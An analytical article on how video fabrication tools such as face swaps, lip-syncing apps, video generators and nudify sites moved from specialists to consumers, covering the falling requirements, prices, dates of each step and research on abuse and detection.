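# How video fabrication tools spread from specialists to ordinary consumers, and what that changes

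## Fabricated video and the people who can make it

Fabricated video is footage, made or altered by artificial intelligence (AI), that shows a person or event as it never was. In 2018, a New York Times journalist needed a rented server and several hundred photographs of himself to put his own face on a film star. Schulz (2020) recounts in *The Deepfake iPhone Apps Are Here* that in 2020 one selfie and an old iPhone did the job about as well in ten minutes. Neither clip would have fooled anybody. Since then, the tools have improved a great deal and many more people have gained access to them. These are separate developments, though evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the other.

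### The techniques

A deepfake is a fabricated video, image or sound recording that depicts a real, identifiable person. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting fake sexual footage of famous women. Academic definitions still reflect that origin. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to classify the definitions in 826 research papers, and corrected it by hand where its reasoning and its answer disagreed. Of the 659 papers that offered a definition, 95% described the transfer of one person's identity onto another, and nearly as many assumed an intent to deceive. Fabricated video needs neither feature. A clip of a riot that never happened may contain no real person, which makes it a fabricated video but not a deepfake, and many people make deepfakes of themselves for fun.

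A face swap replaces the face in existing footage with another person's and leaves everything else, including the body and the setting, as the camera recorded it. In Schulz's phone clip, for example, his own face replaces that of the late-night host Seth Meyers.

Reenactment makes a person in a photograph or video move or speak as someone else dictates. A columnist in Nation Thailand described a phone app, Avatarify, that needs only one photograph. When the user grimaces at the selfie camera, the face in the photograph grimaces too. The most common form of reenactment is lip-syncing, which mainly alters the mouth to match a new soundtrack. A KQED broadcast showed a lip-synced Mark Zuckerberg saying things he never said about data and control of the future.

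A video generator is a model that produces new footage from a text description, a photograph or both, without needing existing video. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are well-known examples. A user might supply a snapshot of a man on a beach and type that he turns and runs, and the model generates the running, the back of his head and the rest of the beach. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrival of such systems as a step from tampering with evidence to fabricating events.

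A "nudify tool" is a site, app or bot that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image or video, whatever method it uses. An early one, DeepNude, shut down in June 2019. Ding and Suresh (2025) note in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that it worked only on women because its training pictures showed women. The output of nudify tools is called synthetic intimate imagery when it shows a real person who did not consent.

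Most of these tools are built on a general model that somebody else trained, and much depends on how the developer released that model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and give customers access through a website, where staff can monitor requests and refuse them. Other developers publish the weights as a file that anyone can download, run and modify, which makes the model "open-weight". *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) points out that after the download, the developer can no longer see what anyone does with the model. Users can also attach a small add-on model, usually a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation"), which adapts the general model to one person or style from a handful of pictures.

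*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the resulting supply chain. A developer publishes a model's weights, a hosting site distributes them, hobbyists adapt them for particular uses, and someone builds an adapted version into an app with an upload button. The app's users need not know about the earlier stages. A single release by one company can lead to a great many tools.

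Misleading video can also be made without AI, by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage. The result is called a cheap fake. In May 2019 a doctored clip made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. In January 2020 an excerpt from a speech by Joe Biden circulated without its context, making him appear to voice the white nationalist ideas he was criticising.

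Ordinary editing, such as cropping or colour correction, changes how footage looks but not what it depicts. Some edits fall in a disputed area between ordinary editing and fabrication. Gazis and colleagues give the example of a news picture in which someone has thinned out a crowd. If someone used AI to do this to a video, the result would be a fabricated video, even though nobody's identity had changed. Ordinary editing programs now include AI features, so whether a video counts as fabricated depends not only on the use of AI but also on whether the footage still shows what happened.

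### Four kinds of maker

Until late 2017, the people making fabricated video were mostly researchers. Fortune (2018) dates the change to the Reddit user's release of his code, and notes that a well-known fake of Barack Obama had required 56 hours of sample recordings, which exist for a president but few other people. Since then, researchers have contributed mainly through what they publish. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that amateurs on that site, the largest of its kind until it closed in May 2025, regularly discussed and used recent academic work.

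Those amateurs are the skilled hobbyists, who have no laboratory but have learned the software, gathered pictures of their targets and found a powerful enough computer. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes their communities as the place where newcomers learn from experienced members, and more than half of the forum threads that Han and colleagues collected (4,666 of 8,198) were in the section on creation tools. The group is small but produces a lot. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that a small core of makers kept the exchange going on an anonymous message board where users request fake sexual images, and that one of them posted 780 items in a sample covering 41 days.

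Some sellers make fakes to order. In the 58 MrDeepFakes posts that named a price, the average asked or offered was $87.50 per video, and prices ranged from $1 to $1,500. The trade has also spread to mainstream sites. Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, in *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, found 593 listings for sexually explicit AI work on a large general freelance marketplace. Of the sellers, 74.9% had joined in 2025, compared with 28.0% of sellers in the marketplace's ordinary categories. This is evidence that the trade in AI sexual content is growing, but it is weaker evidence of growth in fakes of real people. About 83% of the listings advertised features that could produce a deepfake, but only 1.4% required the customer to send photographs of a real person, and many offered invented characters for subscription sites.

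Ordinary consumers lack the hobbyist's skills and use an app, a website or a bot. *My body is not your Porn (2026)*, a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a chat room with more than 220,000 participants where a bot turned a woman's photograph into a fake sexual image within seven seconds.

Consumers can also commission a fake instead of making one. The same history records that a middle-school student commissioned a sexual deepfake of two 15-year-old girls in 2021. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studies a site where people without the time or skill to make content themselves post paid requests for others to fulfil. More people have therefore always been able to obtain a fake than to make one. Easy software made access cheaper and faster, and it removed the seller, who was at least one other person who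 knew about the fake.

### From a tool to a harm

The phrase "threat landscape" comes from security work. For fabricated video, it means who can harm whom, how often, what the maker spends and what the target loses. These can change independently. Who can make a fake depends on skill and money. Who can be targeted depends largely on source material, since a method that needs hundreds of photographs threatens actresses and politicians, while one that needs a single photograph threatens anyone with a profile picture. Frequency is the hardest to establish because most fakes are made in private. The maker spends a few dollars, and Gazis and colleagues add that producing a fake is cheaper than thoroughly authenticating a recording.

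Cui and colleagues report that people who are not celebrities make up 55.8% of the targets in their sample, against 4.7% in earlier studies. They attribute the difference mainly to easier technology, which is probably part of the explanation. Some of the difference must also come from where the researchers looked, because MrDeepFakes, where some of the earlier research took place, allowed only celebrities as targets, and the message board in the newer study has no such rule.

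The same care is needed with four claims that public discussion tends to run together: that a tool exists, that a novice can use it, that many people do use it, and that harm follows. (A novice is a person with no training in making deepfakes or in machine learning.)

Finding a fabrication tool proves that it exists, but counting such tools is harder. A study published by USENIX, a computing association, examined twenty nudify sites as of August 2024 and found that some let outsiders build further sites on the same underlying system, so the twenty sites may represent fewer than twenty tools. A tool's existence is also weak evidence of what a beginner can do with it. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users? (2023)* reports that 58.6% of 29 participants, using software the researchers had chosen for them, managed to make a target person appear to speak a set sentence, but human examiners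 judged every one of the resulting videos to be fake. The tools have changed since 2023, so the gap between operating a tool and making a convincing video may be different today.

Even if a novice can make a good fake, it is unclear whether many do. Participants in an experiment have a task, a deadline and a researcher who wants the fake, but people outside the laboratory need a reason to try, and price or law may put them off. Evidence of use has to come from downloads, visits and posts, which are all indirect. Avatarify had more than 6 million downloads within months, but that figure doesn't show how many people made anything, or of whom. Mai and colleagues warn that the public signals about open-weights models are often self-reported and easy to falsify, and that they vanish once a model moves to private channels. Averages can also mislead. *Deepfakes on Demand (2025)*, a study of downloadable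 models that imitate real people, found 2,804 accounts on one site that had uploaded at least one model with a "celebrity" label. They had uploaded about 12 each on average, but almost half had uploaded exactly one.

Harm doesn't rise in fixed proportion to use. Most of the millions of people who animated a photograph on a phone presumably did nothing worse than make a friend appear to sing. Harm depends on whom the fake shows, what it shows them doing and who sees it. A few makers can do a great deal of harm, and a large audience doesn't imply a large number of makers. As of November 2023, some 1,880 accounts had posted all of the roughly 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes, about 23 each, and the videos had drawn more than 1.5 billion views.

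A fake doesn't always have to be convincing to do harm. Ding and Suresh point out that much synthetic intimate imagery is visibly false, and sometimes labeled as such, but still damages its targets' health, reputation and relationships. A fraudster who imitates a company director, by contrast, gets nothing unless someone believes him. So the examiners' verdict in the 2023 experiments would be reassuring about fraud but hardly at all about sexual abuse.

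### Why figures for still images cannot stand in for video

Much of the best evidence on deepfakes concerns still images or combines them with video. The add-on models counted in *Deepfakes on Demand* generate stills. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 95% were for a still image, a model or an add-on model, and the other 5% covered video and everything else. Kamachee and colleagues cite a model-sharing site that reported 600 million downloads of images and videos in 2024, but that total doesn't separate the two.

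Video is harder to fabricate than a still image because each frame must also match the frames before and after it in the shape of the face, the light and the movement of the lips. According to Kamachee and colleagues, photorealistic stills became easy to make in 2022, and video crossed a similar threshold only in 2025. A 2023 figure for images therefore dates from a time when fabricating stills was already easy but fabricating video was not.

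Video also takes more money and computing power to generate than images. Cui and colleagues found that, within one commercial family of models, a clip cost about 17 times as much as a picture. Running a common image generator at home required 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, and a common video generator required 24, more than many people's computers have. In South Korea, customers paid roughly 2,000 won for a fake image and 13,000 for a fake video.

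The message-board data suggest that dividing the image figure by a constant would not correct for all this. Video made up 34% of the 24,105 items that Cui and colleagues identified there in early 2026, far more than a 17-fold difference in cost would lead one to expect. (The share is, if anything, slightly too high, since the researchers checked 200 videos by hand, found that over 98% were AI-made sexual content, and counted all the remaining videos as such.) Videos also showed people who were not celebrities more often than images did, at 60% against 53%.

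Their explanation is that makers of celebrity images often rely on add-on models trained on many pictures of one famous person, while a video generator can start from a single photograph of anyone. If that is right, a count of images may overstate how much video exists and understate how exposed private people are to it. Most of the clips lasted between five and eight seconds, which is long enough to humiliate someone but too short for a speech, so even an accurate count of videos covers only some of the ways fabricated video might be used.

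The best way to judge how far these tools have spread is to start with what a person needs to make a fake, since that determines who can make one. The next question is when each need fell away, and for which kind of fake. Tests on novices then show whether fakes really became easier for untrained people to make, and counts of tools and users show how many people took advantage. It makes sense to ask about effects on sexual abuse, fraud and politics only after that. Restrictions come last, because judging whether a ban worked requires knowing how much use and harm there was before it.

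## What a maker needs, and how each requirement fell

To fabricate a video of somebody else, a person needs skill, source material, computing power, money, time and permission. Skill means choosing the software, preparing pictures for it, and noticing and fixing its mistakes. Source material means pictures of the target and, for some methods, footage to put the face into or a recording of a voice. Computing power means a machine that can run the model and, with older methods, train one. Time includes both the hours a machine works unattended and the hours a person has to spend working at it. Permission matters because a company that runs a tool can refuse a request, an app store can refuse to carry the tool, and a law can forbid the result.

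Money can replace most of the other requirements. A customer on MrDeepFakes could pay someone else for the skill, and a hobbyist without a powerful computer could rent one. A fall in one requirement therefore matters most to people who already meet the rest. A free app is no use to someone without a picture of the target, but it makes a great difference to a teenager who has no money but has classmates' photographs on their phone.

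A person has access to fabricated video if they can make a fake of a stated quality with what they have. Without the stated quality, "access" means very little. In March 2022 hackers released a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, announcing a surrender. It fooled hardly anyone. Fortune (2022) explained that good results took the right data, the right length of training and a lot of careful manual editing, and that perhaps only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake. Phone apps that put the user's face on a celebrity had by then been around for two years, and millions of people could use them to make a fake that would amuse their friends, though not one that might fool suspicious soldiers.

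### Two amateurs, two years apart

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, published his attempt on 4 March 2018. He used FakeApp, a program anyone could download for free, but he had help from a technologist at the newspaper and from a Reddit user known only as Derpfakes. Schulz, who later retraced the steps, reports that the first task was to find or rent a moderately powerful computer. Roose's laptop might have needed days or weeks for each video, and a rented server, which cost $85.96, cut that to hours. The team took several hundred photographs of Roose's face with different expressions and fed them to the software along with pictures of the celebrities. One video took eight hours of training, and another ran overnight.

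Roose was unimpressed by the eight-hour result: "Only the legally blind would mistake the person in the video for me." A notice of his column, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too* (2018), nevertheless called such swaps "relatively easy" and referred to "few traces of manipulation". The process was easy compared with a film studio's work, but Roose, a newspaper columnist, did it with a budget and two assistants.

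In April 2020 Schulz, writing for the legal site Lawfare, tried the same thing on a nearly three-year-old iPhone with a corner missing from its screen. He downloaded an app called Familiar, took a selfie and picked a short clip of Seth Meyers from a list. This took about ten minutes and cost nothing. He used one picture, whereas Roose had used 417 for the actor Ryan Gosling and 1,861 for Chris Pratt. Almost all apps of this kind did their computing on the phone itself, in less than a couple of minutes.

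Schulz judged his clip at least as convincing as Roose's, a modest claim given that faces from the apps tended to look like two people fused together. The comparison therefore shows that the cost of reaching the same low quality fell sharply between the two years. The test has obvious weaknesses, since only one person tried each method and each man judged his own work. Both also used footage of late-night hosts, and Veltman (2026), in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, reports that deepfakes of such hosts are easier to create than other kinds. This is probably because a host sits at the same desk, in the same light, facing the camera.

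One requirement had become stricter, as some apps limited the material people could use. FakeApp accepted any faces and footage its user could find. Familiar offered only a preset list of mostly harmless clips, and Apple removed pornographic apps, although it missed some. Schulz found one app that let users upload both the face and the target picture and seemed to have nothing to prevent sexual fakes, but it produced only still images. Someone intent on sexual abuse would have found the phone apps of 2020 much easier to use than FakeApp, but much less useful for that purpose.

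Quality improved in later trials. For Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023), a reporter used HeyGen, a commercial service, to create an avatar of herself. Once she had the avatar, making a short segment took less than five minutes, and friends and family found it convincing, or "convincing and creepy". The remaining faults were small. HeyGen mispronounced names, so she had to spell her own as "Eena Freed", and she needed a couple of attempts to get the video right.

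The trial closest to Schulz's conditions comes from Truepic, a company that sells tools for authenticating pictures. After OpenAI released Sora 2 in 2025, Truepic's staff tried to re-create an earlier, fairly carefully made deepfake. They uploaded one picture to publicly available tools and had a video in ten minutes, for free and without any coding. They called it less artistic than the original but equally lifelike. Truepic has an interest in alarming results, so its judgment of how lifelike the video was carries less weight. The number of pictures, the time and the money required are easier to check, and they match those of 2020.

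*I just used Gemini Avatar to make an AI clone of myself* (Maring, June 2026) describes a Google tool that copies a user's face and voice for use in generated videos. To set it up, the user looks into a phone camera, slowly turns their head from side to side and reads aloud (Android Authority, *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*). The tool takes almost no skill to use, but it comes with more conditions than any of the earlier tools. Google limits the feature to adults with a paid plan and excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (*Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*). Each video carries an invisible watermark. Because the person depicted has to do this set-up on camera, the tool is poorly suited to faking anyone else.

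### Why one photograph became enough

FakeApp built a new model for every pair of people. The model consisted of one shared encoder and two decoders. An encoder is a network that squeezes a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder is a network that redraws a picture from such a list. In training, the encoder E received pictures of both people. One decoder, D1, redrew only the first person and the other, D2, only the second. The software adjusted all three networks to bring the redrawn pictures as close as possible to the originals, which means making this sum small over all pictures *a* of the first person and *b* of the second:

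|D1(E(a)) − a| + |D2(E(b)) − b|

Because both decoders share one encoder, it tends to record what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the turn of the head, the shape of the mouth and the direction of the light. Each decoder supplies the features of its own person. To swap the faces, the software encodes each frame of the first person and passes the result to the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression. The software then blends that face into the frame.

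This design explains why Roose had so much to do. A decoder can draw well only the angles and expressions in its training photographs, so he needed hundreds of varied ones. It learns faces from scratch, so training took eight hours. A decoder trained on Gosling can't draw Pratt, so each new pair required new pictures and more training. The user also had to judge when to stop training and then clean up the result, skills that Fortune still found rare in 2022.

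The need for source material fell before the need for skill did. Two artists made the fake Mark Zuckerberg video of June 2019 with an advertising company, Canny. According to the World Economic Forum's *This video of Mark Zuckerberg shows how hard it is to deal* (2019), Canny trained its own algorithm on a 21-second clip of Zuckerberg and a video of a voice actor reading the script. The picture was more convincing than the voice. At 25 frames a second, the clip contained about 500 pictures, not far from the number Roose's team collected of him. Nobody had to pose for these, and a short interview supplies as many, but the project still needed a specialist firm.

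The next kind of model moved the training from the user to the developer. It learns from footage of a great many people instead of learning two faces thoroughly. In a typical exercise, the network receives one picture of a person and must reproduce a different frame of the same person, given the pose and expression in that frame. Because there are too many faces to memorise, it has to learn a general procedure for taking identity from one source and movement from another. Recent video models also separate identity from movement. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, explains in an article for the University at Buffalo (2026) that this allows one motion to fit many different people.

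The finished model then takes a new face as an input. One selfie replaces several hundred photographs, a minute or two of computing replaces eight hours, and the user no longer has to decide when training is complete. The likeness is somewhat weaker, because a single frontal photograph shows neither the profile nor, usually, the teeth, and the model fills the gaps with what it has learned from other people. This may partly explain why the apps of 2020 produced a blend of two faces.

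Face swaps and reenactment still needed a recorded performance, such as a clip of Seth Meyers or a recording of an actor. Video generators removed that requirement too. Most current ones are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds noise to real footage and the model learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description and often by a photograph that determines how the person and the setting look. The movement comes from patterns in the training footage. Some of the newest models also generate sound, so Canny would not have needed a voice actor if it had used one of them.

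For *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) used open-weight generators of this type to build a collection of 20,445 videos for testing detection software. The clips last four to six seconds, compared with about two for an older generation of open models. Their faces are close to real ones on one automatic measure. Software that locates 68 points on a face placed all of them confidently in 88.6% of frames, against 93.2% and 89.1% for two sets of real videos and 50.9% for the best of nine earlier collections of AI video. Human raters preferred the new clips in 71–77% of comparisons with each earlier collection, but this does not show that people would take them for real.

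To get these results, Leotta and colleagues had an AI model describe 1,363 real videos under eight headings, and human annotators checked each description. The team then adapted the descriptions to each generator, picked the starting frames by hand, inspected every clip for faults, and revised and reran the ones that failed. Their figures show what a careful operator can get from freely downloadable models, and a casual user's first attempt would presumably look worse. Since software can draft the description of a scene, most of the remaining skill is in recognising a bad result and rewording the request, neither of which requires knowledge of machine learning.

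Small add-on models brought back training for a particular person, at a fraction of the old cost. A layer of a large model is essentially a d × d table of numbers, W, and retraining the layer would mean adjusting all d² of them. Low-rank adaptation, the usual technique, leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, so that the layer becomes W + BA. B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is small, so training sets only 2dr numbers. If d is 3,000 and r is 16, that is 96,000 numbers instead of nine million, or about 1%.

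*Deepfakes on Demand* puts the minimum for adapting a still-image model at about 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The procedure resembles Roose's but takes a thirtieth of the time, and it works because the general model already contains most of the necessary information about faces. The same technique can adapt video models, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study of the sites that sell such fakes. A user who downloads an add-on model that someone else has trained needs no pictures.

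### Who owns the machine

The general models required less of the user but needed more powerful hardware. The eight generators that Leotta and colleagues selected have 1.3 billion to 24 billion parameters, or weights, and run on anything from consumer to data-centre graphics cards. In the commonly used half-precision format, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the smallest model's weights need about 2.6 gigabytes of memory and the largest model's about 48.

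The smallest model cannot start from a photograph, the feature that matters most for faking a private person. Of the seven that can, one has 5 billion parameters, which take up about 10 gigabytes. The other six have at least 14 billion, or 28 gigabytes, which is more than the 24 gigabytes on the largest cards hobbyists usually own. These sizes are estimates based on parameter counts, not the developers' stated requirements, and they leave out the working memory a model uses while it generates a clip. Storing each parameter in fewer bytes can cut the requirement by half or more, usually with some loss of quality. Cui and colleagues' figure of 24 gigabytes for a common video generator is consistent with these estimates.

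The requirement may keep falling. *Small models, big threats* (2026) uses performance data on more than 5,000 open models to argue that capability is moving into smaller models while better hardware makes them easier to run. Those are language models, though, and the trend could be slower for video models, which have to keep many frames consistent at once.

Most people never have to supply the hardware, because somebody else does. Roose rented a whole server and had a technologist to help, whereas a website's customer uses the operator's machine for a few seconds and sees only an upload button. Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, found that some nudify sites returned a picture in barely 15 seconds to customers who needed neither a graphics card nor any idea of how the software worked. Some sites even offered to collect the source pictures from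 Instagram.

Ready-made templates removed a different burden, deciding what to make. Immerse's *Deepfake Tools of the Trade* follows a joke format in which any face sings "Baka Mitai", a karaoke song from a video game. At first people made these clips with open-source software and YouTube tutorials. After the format spread on TikTok, somebody turned it into an app, and almost anyone could make one. The template fixes the choices a beginner would get wrong, such as which footage to use and how the head should move. Templates have also reached general-purpose tools, and Google's *Gemini Omni* advertises them along with video-making "as easy as having a conversation".

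When a tool depends on a company's templates or servers, the company can also refuse requests, and a company that supplies the clips decides what the user may appear in. Leotta and colleagues left commercial generators out of their collection partly because the companies' safeguards prevented unrestricted generation of people, so these refusals hinder even researchers. With open weights, no company can refuse a request, but the user has to supply the hardware and the know-how. For a few years, this trade-off gave people some protection from would-be abusers who had neither money nor skill.

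A site that runs an open-weight model on its own server and makes no checks removes both obstacles. None of the twenty sites that Gibson and colleagues studied checked whether the person in the picture had consented, and four never required a login, even to buy credits and generate images. Permission was still required, since laws applied and the sites depended on payment firms and app stores that could cut them off, but users were no longer refused when they tried to make a fake.

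### What a fake costs

Hobbyists who made videos to order sold skill, pictures, computing and time in one package. Gibson and colleagues compared the average price on MrDeepFakes, $87.50 per video, with an average of $0.64 on nudify sites, about 137 times less, and concluded that the barriers had collapsed. The ratio exaggerates the fall in price because the nudify sites produced mostly still images.

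The Institute for Strategic Dialogue published a fuller price list in 2026. Sites typically give away one to five attempts and then charge $0.10 to $0.50 per generation. Credit bundles cost $9.99 to $49.99, and subscriptions cost $9.99 to $19.99 a month. The institute also reports that some services offer pictures for "as little as $1", which seems inconsistent with the per-generation prices unless the lowest rates apply only to bulk purchases.

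Multiplying the $0.64 average by 17, the gap that Cui and colleagues found between clips and pictures, roughly corrects for the difference between stills and video. The result is about $11 per video, an eighth of the price of a commission. South Korean customers paid a similar price for a fake video, 13,000 won, or about nine dollars. This comparison may overstate the fall in price, because a generated clip usually lasts a few seconds and a commissioned video could run much longer. The price per second of footage may hardly have fallen.

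The minimum price of getting any result at all has fallen much more clearly. Some posts on MrDeepFakes listed prices as low as $1, but the buyer still had to find the forum and make a deal with a stranger. A free attempt on a website requires neither step, and often doesn't require a payment card. That probably matters more to a curious 14-year-old than any average price.

### More makers and better fakes

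*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of the falling cost of training AI models. This cost drops as chips become cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same investment buys better performance, which lets the best-funded developers do things that nobody could do before.

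Between 2018 and 2020, the quality of an amateur face swap stayed about the same, but making one went from requiring a rented server, two helpers and a day's work to taking one person ten minutes on a phone. This change was almost purely an access effect. Between 2020 and the Truepic trial, the requirements stayed the same and the quality rose, so the performance effect had reached people who spend nothing. It also improved tools at the top of the range, where companies with large budgets now sell generators that produce whole scenes with sound.

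Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that people have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. This fits Roose, who trained his own, but not Schulz, who trained nothing. If the assumption held for video, individuals would have no generator until they could afford to train one, which may never happen. They got one much sooner, when companies that could afford the training published the weights or opened a website. The longer version of the paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), describes hosted access, integration into products and published weights as other ways capabilities spread, and data as a possible bottleneck.

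Falling training costs widen access gradually, and observers can track them from year to year. Releasing a model widens access within a day, because everyone with suitable hardware gets the result of an investment that only a few companies could make. For fabricated video, release decisions have probably widened access more than cheaper chips have, although cheaper chips made those models affordable to build in the first place.

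Pilz and colleagues also discuss performance ceilings, levels beyond which further improvement has no practical use. Software already reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so a better reader would add very little. Where such a ceiling exists, the leaders stop pulling ahead and everyone else catches up. Fabricated video seems to have one when the only judge is a person glancing at a phone. Once a five-second clip of a talking face passes as real to that viewer, a film studio's version has no advantage over a teenager's. Longer scenes and clips that a close relative of the target will study carefully are still some way from that point.

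Some fakes also have to get past software, and for those, better quality may never stop mattering. In what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, all the value comes from doing better than an opponent, so even a small lead remains valuable. Leotta and colleagues tested 15 detectors on their new videos. Those that examine faces scored an average of 27 points lower than on older fakes, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Further training on the new videos closed the gap but made the detectors worse at catching older fakes. A fraudster using last year's free model is at a disadvantage against a bank that keeps its detectors up to date, but not against the bank's customers.

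## Dating the steps from laboratory to phone

Claims about how fast fabrication tools have spread, or how far a free model trails the best commercial one, depend on dates. Dates for these tools are easy to find and to misuse. The same technology can seem to have spread slowly when measured from a laboratory paper and quickly when measured from a phone app.

A dating rule helps. It takes one narrowly stated capability, such as swapping a face into an existing clip, and looks for five marks, each with its own kind of evidence:

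1. The first research demonstration. The evidence is a dated paper, or results that the builders showed in public on a known date. A company's preview counts, although the company picks the clips and outsiders can't test the system.
2. The first public code or weights. The evidence is the creation date of a public repository or of a model's download page. A promise to publish doesn't count.
3. The first program that needs no coding. The evidence is the developer's release post or a news report from the same weeks. A website with an upload button counts as a program.
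4. The first phone app. The evidence is an app-store listing, a press release or a dated account by someone who used the app.
5. The first mass use. The evidence is a dated count of at least a million downloads, visitors or users. The million is arbitrary.

Each date the rule gives is the latest the step could have taken place, because someone may have taken it earlier without leaving a record. The marks don't have to come in this order, since a company can sell an app without ever publishing code.

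### Swapping a face into a clip

The 2020 survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* dates the first more or less automated face-swapping systems to between 2004 and 2008. Those systems worked on photographs, so automated face swapping in video came a few years later.

The method that spread came from outside the universities. Timothy Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford, dates the start of the Reddit forum for deepfakes to 2 November 2017. *Tracing the Technology Origin of a Presidential Candidate Deepfake* (2020), by the security firm Nisos, dates it to December, probably because the press noticed the forum then.

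The code became public within weeks. The Ecosyste.ms index entry *deepfakes_faceswap* lists 15 December 2017 as the creation date of one repository. The uploader included a message in which the original author called the code "embarrassingly simple" and not worth keeping secret. Running it required a modern graphics card and the programming language Python.

FakeApp removed the need for Python in January 2018. Its release post, quoted in Reason's *FakeApp*, promised to take users through the whole process without code. Nisos found discussion of the program in archived posts from early January, whereas VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* dates it to the middle of the month. Reason mistakenly credits the program to the user "deepfakes", but its maker had no connection to him, according to The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by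 AI* (2018).

The technology took much longer to reach phones. Zao, a face-swapping app from the Chinese social-media company Momo, appeared on Friday 30 August 2019 and needed only one portrait. MIT Technology Review reported that by Sunday it was the most downloaded free entertainment app in China's Apple store. Reuters' *Chinese face-swapping app goes viral, sparks privacy concerns* (2019) put its weekend downloads in the millions. Zao may not have been the first such app, since the Los Angeles Times' *China's red-hot face-swapping app provokes privacy concern* (2019) mentions another, Yanji, in fifth place on the same chart.

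The equivalent outside China was Reface, which reached the Apple and Google app stores in January 2020. Holmes (2020) reported in *Popular deepfake apps are making it easier than ever* that it had 42 million downloads by late September.

Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of 'Deepfake' celebrity porn videos* reports that FakeApp passed 100,000 downloads soon after its release, so setting the threshold at 100,000 instead of a million would date "mass use" about a year and a half earlier. A million fits better because FakeApp users still had about a day's work to do after downloading the app, while Zao users had little left to do.

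### Making a person say given words

*Video Rewrite, Origins of Deepfakes* dates the first fully automatic system to 1997. Christoph Bregler, Michele Covell and Malcolm Slaney built it for dubbing films. The software learned which mouth shapes go with which sounds, then altered existing footage to fit a new soundtrack. Face2Face, in 2016, transferred one person's expressions to another person's video in real time, and the synthetic Obama of 2017 generated mouth movements from a recording of his voice, but neither project gave the public a tool.

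The public came to video fabrication through face-swapping software instead. *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories* (Resnick, 2018) describes how BuzzFeed used FakeApp in April 2018 to put the actor Jordan Peele's mouth into old footage of Obama. A program that needed no coding could therefore make a president appear to say things he had not said, provided that the maker could imitate his voice. Peele is well known for his Obama impression, but most people would have had to hire an impressionist.

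A phone app for reenactment existed even before the face-swapping code was public. Nisos found an October 2017 press release for Mug Life, an iPhone app that animates a photograph of a face. It is unclear whether that version could make the face speak a sentence the user chose. Schulz reports that by April 2020 the app could, for $12 a year, make a still image say whatever the user wanted.

Later that year lip-syncing became a craze. Holmes describes TikTok clips in which Obama, Vladimir Putin and an Easter Island head mouth the same lyrics. People making these memes picked a clip or song somebody else had prepared, so September 2020 is a fair date for mass use of preset lip-syncing, but early for mass use of lip-syncing to one's own script.

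Speech has since become one of many features in video generators. For instance, xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 turns a text description and an optional picture into up to ten seconds of video with dialogue, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*.

### Generating a new scene with a chosen person in it

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 and put an updated version into an iPhone app in September 2025, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The app peaked at around a million daily users soon afterwards. The preview is an early date to start from, because it showed scenes OpenAI had chosen, not private individuals such as a user's neighbour. By the time of Truepic's 2025 trial, one uploaded photograph was enough to put a particular person into a new clip. Rival websites could animate a picture before Sora's app existed, so people who couldn't code had such tools somewhat earlier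 than September 2025.

*Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives October 2025 as the release month of LTX-2, an open-weight model that generates video with sound. Open-weight models that generate silent video came earlier. The month on such a list is when a model appeared, which may not be when its developer published the weights.

| Mark | Swapping a face into a clip | Making a person say given words | New scene with a chosen person |
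|---|---|---|---|
| Research demonstration | 2004–08, photographs only; *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* | 1997; *Video Rewrite, Origins of Deepfakes* | February 2024, a preview; *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* |
| Public code or weights | December 2017, 108–167 months later; Ecosyste.ms | December 2017, 240–251 months later, for makers who could act the part; Ecosyste.ms | By October 2025, at most 20 months later; Artificial Analysis |
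| Program without coding | January 2018, 1 month later; Nisos | By April 2018, 4 months later; Resnick | By September 2025, at most 19 months after the preview; *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* |
| Phone app | August 2019, 19 months later; Reuters | By April 2020, 24 months later; Schulz | By September 2025, 19 months after the preview; *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* |
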